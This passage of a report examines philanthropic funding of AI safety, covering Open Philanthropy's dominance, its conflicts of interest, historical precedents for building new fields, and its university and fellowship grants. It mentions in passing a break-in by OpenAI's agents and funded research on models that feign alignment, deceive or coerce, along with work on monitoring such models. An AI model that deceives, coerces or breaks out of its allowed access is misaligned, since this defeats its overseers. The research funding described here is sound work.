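Field-building includes recruitment through courses, career advice, mentoring and grants to people changing careers. The totals don't list policy work by name, so they can't show its share, but Open Philanthropy had supported policy work for years. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites as one inspiration the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons after the Cold War. That government programme made a dangerous technology safer, but its officials knew what the weapons were and where to find most of them, while people who write AI policy have to plan for systems that don't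 exist yet.

Even the technical money went largely to work that makes AI safer only indirectly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the 2024 grants, mostly by their names, and judged that the majority went to "meta" work instead of methods for making systems safe. Open Philanthropy itself reported spending about $25 million that year, roughly half its technical total, on tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic used some of these tests to check whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Such tests reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results, but without them it is hard to know which safeguards a model needs.

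Berger conceded in 2025 that technical spending had grown too slowly. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior specialists and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. It was then slow to notice that better AI models had made safety experiments more useful. A new call for proposals helped raise technical spending to $157 million across more than 200 grants.

### One funder's judgement

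A field with one dominant funder is exposed to that funder's mistakes. By the outside count, Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million of the $111.2 million spent on AI safety in 2024, or 57%. Using Open Philanthropy's own figure of $168 million instead would raise its share to 78%, but that figure includes kinds of work that the count left out for other funders too. When Open Philanthropy's staff recruit founders for organisations they have designed, they also decide which ideas are tried.

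Open Philanthropy's power to end funding matters as much as its power to grant it. It gave the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. A grantee that receives an exit grant must find another funder quickly, and few funders have comparable budgets.

Some evidence suggests that funding doesn't determine what gets researched. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. It also found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But while companies and universities can study interpretability without philanthropic money, an independent group that investigates those companies may have no other source of income.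 Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the kind of expertise found at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If he is right, his organisation's choices, both good and bad, have mattered a great deal.

Coefficient Giving says it wants more funders, and it lets some donors choose from a menu of grants, partly to widen the range of people making decisions. This helps if the donors choose for themselves, but if they mostly follow Coefficient Giving's advice, grantees gain a second source of money and still depend on the same judgement. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes a stronger remedy, which was an earlier plan to make Open Philanthropy and EA Funds (a group of smaller funds)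 more independent of each other.

Readers of the recruitment post disputed the claim that staff were the bottleneck. One named five organisations that he believed could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that SFF gives away millions after part-time advisers have studied applications for a month or two, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy that method if it works. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some organisations were deliberately looking for other donors, that others could use more money but not well enough to justify choosing them over other grants, and that some were waiting for a review. The last reason partly supports the criticism, since a quick and imperfect review might do more good than a long queue. Another reader said that the grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and called for a public reckoning with it.

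### Personal ties and unpublished grants

Karnofsky's "echo chamber" came partly from personal and professional connections. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the AI programme in 2016, had been at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on science while he was an AI researcher at Baidu. Karnofsky regarded such connections as an advantage, because a funder without them could easily back bad research or alienate the scientists it needed. These connections help a funder understand proposals, but a funder with them is also more likely to hear about its friends' projects first and to find their assumptions natural.

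Berger disclosed in his 2026 letter that his wife had joined MATS, a grantee, as a research manager the previous December, after a decade as a data scientist at Uber. Disclosure lets outsiders look for favouritism, but preventing it requires keeping the conflicted person out of the decision. These safeguards matter more now that approval is quicker and only two people handle a typical grant. One reader of the recruitment post also objected that the young hires it used as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

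Open Philanthropy's grants database was incomplete, which limited what outsiders could check. Open Philanthropy said it usually left out other donors' grants to avoid taking credit for them or confusing them with Good Ventures' money. It also acknowledged that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work, and considered retiring it. Donors may have good reasons for privacy, but Coefficient Giving could publish yearly totals by type of work without naming anyone. That would at least show how much of the giving it advises on is missing from the public record.

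Open Philanthropy's staff don't always make the final decision either. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* argued that it no longer made sense to talk about "OP funding X", because grantees needed to know what Good Ventures would accept on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The comment implies that in some areas, what Good Ventures was willing to fund no longer matched what the staff considered cost-effective. A project in one of those areas could convince every grantmaker on the staff and still get nothing from Good Ventures, so its best chance of funding would be from another donor.

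Relying on Moskovitz's fortune is also a risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that his wealth is heavily exposed to AI, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the next wave of donations depends on two AI companies going public. A fall in AI share prices could therefore hurt both Good Ventures and the donors who were meant to make the field less dependent on it.

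## How earlier philanthropies created scientific fields

Other foundations had dominated young fields long before Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy's staff studied several of these cases, partly to learn whether a funder can deliberately create a field. The record suggests that money can greatly speed up a field's growth, but how often this works is much less clear.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff studied

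In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a casebook of 100 foundation projects that its authors considered among the most successful since 1900. Fourteen especially impressed him. These were nine of the 22 projects from before 1950 and five of the 78 later ones. He suspected that philanthropy had become more crowded. Government health spending in the United States rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009, which left foundations fewer obvious gaps to fill. He also saw many good choices of problem in the casebook but few clever tactics.

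Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, reached a similar view of tactics. He had run MIRI and by then worked for Open Philanthropy. He looked for fields that had good written histories and resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016, and wrote about bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. Open Philanthropy also supported work by outside historians, including Paul Rubinson's studies of nuclear nonproliferation and of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed arms control.

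Muehlhauser concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build an academic field, and that these often work. They include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. In bioethics, he estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Hastings Center used its share to hire researchers and start the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

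He thought these funders had been lucky. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so when scandals, court cases and government commissions created demand for experts, bioethicists had little competition.

### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for biology lasted longer and followed a more deliberate plan. In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies had mostly paid for buildings and endowments at leading universities. Two of them gave about $28 million to the natural sciences, less than 2% of it directly for research. But American universities soon grew too large for one foundation to influence in this way, so the Rockefeller Foundation had to narrow its focus.

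In 1932 the foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician, to run its natural sciences division, which had roughly $2 million a year. Weaver believed that scientists understood atoms much better than living things, and that biologists needed the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. In 1938 he called the resulting work "molecular biology".

Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes Weaver as a new kind of patron, who chose projects to fit a plan and went looking for scientists to carry them out. Weaver worked mainly through grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, that often brought physical scientists and biologists together. Harold Urey's group at Columbia University used heavy water in biological experiments. In Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh applied radioactive isotopes to physiology. The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge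 for biochemistry, where it separates large molecules by spinning them at great speed. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects.

Weaver reviewed the whole programme in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958). It had cost $88.3 million since 1932, of which $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. Research grants made up 62.5% of the total, fellowships 13.5%, and buildings and endowments less than 8%. About 1,400 people had held fellowships or scholarships. Weaver thought a well-run fellowship programme was probably the safest and best use of a foundation's money.

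Some scientists disliked how much the foundation directed research. When the trustees reviewed the programme in 1934, Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute, warned that grants would tempt researchers away from the questions that really interested them. He also found it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct biology. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of the review, kept the programme but acknowledged that money gave a foundation "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour".

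Weaver's plan also narrowed. He had promoted it to the trustees with talk of breeding "superior men" and bringing sex under rational control. In 1937 the foundation moved hormones and sex research to another division, which left him free to concentrate on chemistry and the cell, the part of the plan that made his programme famous.

After the Second World War, the American government began to spend far more on biology than any foundation could, which gave the scientists Weaver had supported a much richer patron. The budget of the National Institutes of Health grew from $2.4 million in 1945 to $5.5 billion in 1985. Around 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation started to cut its biology grants in the United States, gave about half a dozen groups large final grants, and turned increasingly to agriculture. According to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, Weaver had not wanted federal money to displace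 the foundation's, but the Rockefeller Archive Center names him as the architect of the withdrawal.

### Did Rockefeller money make the field?

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". A forum post, *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, says that Weaver and the foundation "basically created the field" by funding it very early. In his 1958 report for the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver noted that many of the people it had supported later received knighthoods or Nobel Prizes, including a biochemist it had first supported 22 years before his prize. That shows Weaver and his staff could recognise talent. But Weaver himself called each research grant "an experiment without a control", and a foundation that supports many of the best laboratories will fund future prizewinners even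 if they would have succeeded without it.

Historians have argued about the Rockefeller Foundation's role in creating molecular biology since 1982, when Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account. She accepted that the foundation had sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, but denied that it had directly created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. Four historians replied, including Edward Yoxen, who believed that the foundation's choice of problems and methods had changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*, takes Abir-Am's criticism further, arguing that historians who doubt the foundation's central role should also doubt that molecular biology developed by solving problems defined in advance.

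In Kohler's account, Weaver's idea was already common among biologists, and the geneticist T. H. Morgan's school was predicting that the next great advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene. But few other patrons were paying academic scientists to pursue the idea. The foundation probably sped up the field by years because it gave equipment and training to people who already wanted to do this work. A funder whose idea attracts no such people would likely make slower progress.

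### The foundations behind conservative legal thought

Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse the effects of legal rules, developed at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The Urban Institute traces the field partly to a gift of more than half a million dollars that the drugstore owner Charles Walgreen made to the university in 1937. Later the Volker Fund, a foundation sympathetic to free markets, helped bring one of the field's founders to Chicago.

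Henry Manne, an academic skilled at fundraising, then spread law and economics. He ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. He also raised money for fellowships that let economists take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

The John M. Olin Foundation learned of the subject through Manne's work and became its largest funder. In the early 1980s Olin began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Harvard, Yale and Chicago had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more acquired Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. According to Muehlhauser, Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989. Militarist Monitor's *John M. Olin Foundation* reports $13 million from Olin alone between 1987 and 1993,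 and quotes the foundation's former director James Piereson as saying that he saw the programmes as "a way into the law schools". Harvard's law school later received $10 million, its largest grant ever from a foundation, according to Blenkinsopp's *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*.

These sums were small for such a large effect. The Ford Foundation spent nearly $300 million on social-justice grants in 2002 alone, almost as much as Olin had spent on everything since the mid-1970s, according to the Washington Examiner's *Money at Work*. Ronald Coase, who won the 1991 Nobel Prize in economics, doubted that people would have recognised the importance of his work without the field that Olin supported (National Review, 2005). He was not a neutral judge, because his work was part of that field.

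Scholars could also make easy discoveries in the subject. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he had earned tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

Other conservative legal projects failed at first. Donors spent millions of dollars on public-interest law firms that each served a region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon their free-market principles when government intervention helped their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this arrangement in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and urged conservatives to depend less on business and compete over ideas in universities. Many foundations took his advice and moved money to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to new law firms with clearer principles, which won important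 cases at the Supreme Court.

This change of strategy is better evidence about methods than Olin's success alone, because similar donors with similar aims had tried two approaches. But the country was also becoming more conservative. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relied on, studied a separate fellowship scheme for conservatives who wanted to teach law. He found it very hard to distinguish the scheme's effect from that of law schools' greater willingness to hire them (quoted in Cady 2010).

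### Why molecular nanotechnology stalled

In the mid-1980s Eric Drexler and a small group of supporters began promoting molecular nanotechnology. They imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would place atoms precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. The American government eventually invested in nanotechnology, but it largely left Drexler out and backed more practical work in chemistry and materials science. That work now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology.

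Muehlhauser noticed similarities with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Advocates of both ideas appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the scientists closest to their subject. Those scientists resented the publicity and tried to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their professional society's rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Philanthropists' money kept both fields going but did not win them acceptance.

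A simpler explanation is that assemblers and revival may not be feasible. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the quarrels had made any difference.

AI safety began in a similar way, with popular blogs, few technical results and outsiders whom AI researchers found alarmist. But Bostrom's best-selling book won over some of those researchers, so popular writing doesn't necessarily doom a field. AI's continued improvement probably helped more, because it gave computer scientists their own reasons to take the subject seriously, whereas nobody has built a molecular assembler.

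### What the money bought

The sums below are in the dollars of their time and leave out other sources of support.

| Field | Recorded spending | Main uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | $48.9 million on experimental biology, 1932–59 | Project grants, instruments, fellowships | Government became the main American funder |
| Bioethics | $10–20 million, late 1960s to 1970s | Institutes, a journal, courses | Most medical schools required a course by 1984 |
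| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million, 1985–89 | University programmes and centres | Part of mainstream legal scholarship |
| Geriatrics | $451 million by 2012, from the Hartford Foundation | Training, research centres, teaching materials | Much faster growth in the United States |

Fellowships let people enter a field before it has regular jobs for them. Professorships and centres then provide those jobs, and can make rival universities want their own. A shared instrument such as the ultracentrifuge lets researchers study questions they previously could not. Journals give them somewhere to publish work that established fields might ignore, and conferences help them find colleagues. Teles observed that the conservative lawyers came to their meetings mainly for the intellectual stimulation, and formed their valuable networks as a by-product.

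A new field needs continued funding to last. The Hartford Foundation dealt with this partly by helping to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. The National Institutes of Health and other federal agencies supported molecular biology. In nanotechnology, government money went mostly to research by people other than the field's founders, so founders can't assume that public funding will support their version of a field.

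### The missing failures

Histories of successful fields can show that a method can work, but not how often it does. If donors tried to start 100 fields by paying for conferences and fellowships, historians would write much the same books about the successful ones whether ten or 90 succeeded.

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the casebook included no failures alongside its successes, and he thought it gave foundations too much credit. Muehlhauser's study is better because it includes two stalled fields, but his preference for well-documented cases still favoured fields that had become important. His finding that the obvious methods "often work" is encouraging, but because of this bias donors can't treat it as a success rate.

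A successful funder's failures can supply some of the missing evidence. Before the Second World War, Weaver thought applied mathematics and meteorology were both underdeveloped in the United States, and made grants to each outside his main programme. He supported applied mathematics at two universities for several years, and thought this had probably helped the country face the technical problems of defence. He considered the meteorology grants much less successful, and regretted not persuading the trustees to make them larger and longer-lasting. This suggests that persistence matters, although Weaver was judging his own grants.

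### How far AI safety resembles these fields

In 2016 AI safety had no established academic home, as was once true of bioethics. The people closest to AI mostly paid little attention to its long-term dangers. Bioethics is a hopeful precedent, since specialists who began work early were ready when governments wanted advice. AI safety also depended heavily on one funder with a plan, as experimental biology had in the 1930s.

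Weaver's programme had been running for 20 years when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and law and economics took about four decades to enter the mainstream. Funders who expect transformative AI within a few years can't wait that long for a new generation of professors.

AI safety funders also need more than a successful field, because they could fill universities with capable researchers and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Olin, by contrast, wanted law schools to take certain ideas seriously, so new programmes and professors were a large part of what it hoped to achieve.

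The largest difference is the role of industry. In the 1930s drug companies drew on academic research but mainly funded work in their own laboratories, so university biologists needed patrons like the Rockefeller Foundation. Today's AI companies try to hire many of the people safety funders train. They can usually pay more than a university, and they control the most advanced models, which are as important to some safety research as the ultracentrifuge was to biochemistry.

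A company that hires a safety researcher helps the researcher's earlier funder by taking over the cost, much as the federal government did for molecular biology, and can give the researcher better tools. But the company can also choose the questions, limit what the researcher publishes, or move the researcher to work on capabilities (what AI systems can do, rather than how safely they do it). The Rockefeller Foundation had little reason to mind if a drug company used discoveries the foundation had paid for, but an AI safety funder may find that it has trained people who help build the systems it fears.

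The conservative law firms of the 1970s faced a milder version of this problem, because their business backers supported the cause only while it suited their companies. The firms' donors responded by giving more money to universities and independent organisations.

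## Paying universities to study AI safety

AI safety's funders began funding universities in 2015, as the donors behind conservative legal thought had done. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of studying the risks, but thought their fields gave them little incentive. Academics need grants, students and jobs, and hardly anyone offered these for work on AI risk.

### The 2015 research competition

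Early in 2015, after its conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute offered $6 million from Musk's gift for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winners that July. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted systems to recognise when they were failing to cope with a new situation. Other winners studied autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, and policy.

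The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). One of the smaller awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's $6 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's money had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year project left a gap in the budgets for the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's money, which had no such restriction, solved this problem, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their projects over a longer period. The Future of Life Institute announced awards of about $7 million, but its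 archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, now lists $6.5 million.

Many of the projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. It also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the winners included so little work on deep learning partly because the grants were small for such a long application. This was a serious gap because deep learning later produced the systems that safety researchers now worry about most.

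### From one award to a research centre

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, received a small grant that led to a larger one. He proposed to work on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want by observing what they do. If it worked, programmers would not have to write down human values in full, a task Karnofsky had thought they might get wrong. The proposal passed two rounds of review, and Russell received about $340,000 towards his own research and his students'.

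By the following year Russell wanted to open a centre. He also had $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but most of this money was already committed. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) granted Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell's collaborators included Bart Selman of Cornell University, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.

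Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make it easier for students to enter the field and give safety research a secure place within computer science. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, but Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually $7 million, so he still needed other donors. Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of its technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This forecast covered the centre's growth and reputation, which are much easier to check than whether its research made AI safer.

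In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). In January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, partly to train more students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The renewal provided more than twice as much per year as the founding grant.

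Russell's original $340,000 is hard to connect with particular papers or graduates, because by late 2016 four funders were supporting his group, and any of them might have helped pay for a student's paper. The award's main effect may have been to keep a senior professor working on the subject until a larger funder was ready.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

A centre helps students at one university, so Open Philanthropy also funded individual PhD students through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The first class had seven machine learning researchers, chosen from more than 180 applicants (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). The fellowship offered up to five years of support, which by 2021 included tuition, fees and $40,000 a year for living costs (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021).

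| Class | Fellows | Approximate cost over five years | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | Over 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | Over 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | Over 380 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | Not stated |

The five classes had 40 fellows and cost about $8.7 million, or nearly $220,000 per fellow. Interest grew quickly. Open Philanthropy accepted about one in 100 applicants in 2021, down from roughly one in 26 in 2018.

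These figures overstate how many people the money brought into research. Open Philanthropy selected partly for academic excellence, and most winners could probably have found another way to pay for a PhD. Bergal invited students who already had funding to apply if they liked the programme's mission and community. For those students, the fellowship could change what they studied and whom they met, but not whether they took a doctorate. The best test of the programme would be whether fellows were more likely to work on AI safety later than similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

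### The $40 million call and the National Science Foundation

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was offering much more money and asking less of applicants at the start. Its call for technical research proposals set aside roughly $40 million to award over five months. It listed 21 research areas, including experiments on whether a model pretends to share its trainers' goals, and ways to monitor a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, salaries or a new professor's laboratory. People could apply for laboratory funding even if they were also considering jobs in industry.

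The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, had said that the organization found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The surge in technical grants after the call suggests that many researchers had been waiting for someone to ask. The University of Waterloo announced in *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (December 2025) that the two would receive $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI agents. That is more than three times the yearly budget of many 2015 projects, before adjusting for inflation.

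Open Philanthropy also worked through the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that pays for much of American academic research. In its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that. Professors already knew how to apply to NSF, and its grants are prestigious within universities.

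The first awards, totalling $10.9 million, went to 11 projects. NSF named Princeton, Harvard, Michigan and Wisconsin–Madison among the universities. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reported that one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania had won two. Many of the projects concerned self-driving cars, robots or power grids. Only two, led by Harvard and UCLA, had summaries that focused on generative AI. Working with NSF gave Open Philanthropy a share in a much larger programme, but much of the money went to research on dangers less extreme than those that had brought Open Philanthropy into the field.

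### Schmidt Sciences and other recent funders

Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also funded academics. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects in February 2025, at an average of about $370,000 each. The programme favoured technical methods for testing AI systems. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025) names two recipients at the University of Illinois. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists two awards to the university's staff: $500,000 for a team of three and $92,364 for a project on the safety of language models in use.

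The foundation opened further calls in 2026. One offered $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. Another, described in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, sought research on why models learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions, despite their developers' safety training. Coefficient Giving asks similar questions, so a researcher it turns down may still be able to get funding from the foundation.

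Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10%, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation that Schmidt Sciences helped to fund. More of each dollar therefore reaches the researchers, but the university still has to pay for their offices and administration, so it may be less keen to host them. NSF set no such limit in its programme.

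Some newer funders reach academics through personal networks. The research organisation FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers, but considers only people whom established experts nominate. This saves its staff time, but it misses good researchers none of the experts know.

### What the 2015 money achieved

The 2015 competition has the fullest published evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from 37 projects, a little over one each, and 87 workshops, including those that grantees only took part in. Neither figure shows what the researchers would have produced without the money.

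Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to answer that question, and sorted many of the projects by how useful they seemed and how much they seemed to depend on the competition.

| Open Philanthropy's impression | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition | 9 |
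| Policy and strategy work, some of it likely to have happened anyway | 6 |
| Work by effective altruists, who might well have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| Training in reasoning, which Open Philanthropy later funded separately | 2 |

Thirteen of the 37 projects are in the most encouraging groups. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements, because it had not studied the projects in depth. It was also not a neutral judge, because Daniel Dewey, whose opinions the update reports, had helped to run the competition, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication.

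In the update, Open Philanthropy also estimated the effect of its own $1,186,000. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of them had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded these projects without its grant. Two years later, it thought the institute would plausibly have funded some of them by cutting other awards.

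Open Philanthropy's advice may also have mattered. Its adviser Dario Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten went forward and four won funding. Open Philanthropy believed that those four would probably have failed without him, so it could claim some responsibility for between eight and 12 projects, depending on how far the two groups overlapped. Howie Lempel, the programme officer involved, thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time.

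The competition may also have influenced government funders. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the institute's open letter, and Russell persuaded NSF to include similar language in one of its own calls. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might also be connected, but had no specific evidence.

The case that funding made a difference is stronger for Russell's centre. He did not intend to announce the centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide that money soon. A centre might still have opened later, because he had applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but those grants were very competitive.

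### Old work under a new name

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety to win grants. A professor can easily add a paragraph about catastrophic risk to a proposal, and a funder with few technical staff may struggle to tell whether the research itself will change.

How much of this counts as relabelling depends on the definition of safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. On this view, an engineer who has spent years making self-driving cars reliable has been doing AI safety all along. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk. But a donor also needs to know whether the grant changed what the engineer did, because if it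 didn't, the money achieved little, even if the label is honest.

NSF required applicants to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system and how they would test it. This requirement should exclude empty claims, but an engineer already doing the work could meet it easily.

### Losing graduates to companies

AI companies can outbid funders as well as universities. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large companies, and they think that work would do about as much good as making grants. If they are right, the field loses little when a graduate joins a company's safety team. But universities lose a future teacher, and each professor who leaves could have trained many more researchers.

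Besides higher pay, AI companies offer researchers more computing power than universities can. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could afford to train a language model on a handful of chips. Funders can narrow the gap by paying for computing and access to commercial models, though university researchers still can't use unreleased ones. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget more for both computing and salaries.

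### A narrow culture

Transformer also argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared values and ways of producing knowledge, by looking at online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join the forums, choose a career on their advice and then carry the same assumptions into a company or a government.

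Paying outside academics ought to weaken this cycle. The 2015 winners included economists, lawyers and critics of autonomous weapons, and Open Philanthropy identified only eight grants to people or groups within effective altruism. NSF went further, barring employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals. But the 2025 call gave Open Philanthropy more influence over the research. It told applicants it would prioritise its 21 areas, and admitted that these favoured topics its evaluators knew. FAR.AI's nominations could have a similar effect.

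Ahmed and colleagues describe how beliefs spread, which doesn't show that the beliefs are false. Mainstream computer scientists face pressure too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) introduces a special issue of *First Monday* whose editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. An academic who takes money from a safety funder may be trading one set of influences for another, so it helps to have several funders who disagree.

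### Safety research that improves AI

A system that reliably learns what people want is safer, but it is also a better product, so grants for value learning could help companies build and sell more powerful AI.

NSF addressed this by excluding proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. The rule is sensible, but it can't control how others use the results. Some useful research also can't be separated in this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to measure how well AI systems can coerce people or other systems. Some of the abilities involved, such as making credible commitments, also help AI systems cooperate, so a method for improving cooperation might make threats more effective too.

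## Funding AI policy institutions, from CSET to Washington fellowships

Academic research makes AI safer only if companies or governments act on it. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy tried to reach the American government directly by giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. The grant was about ten times what it had given to found Russell's centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy later supported the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises policymakers, and a fellowship that places technical specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

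### Why a security think tank

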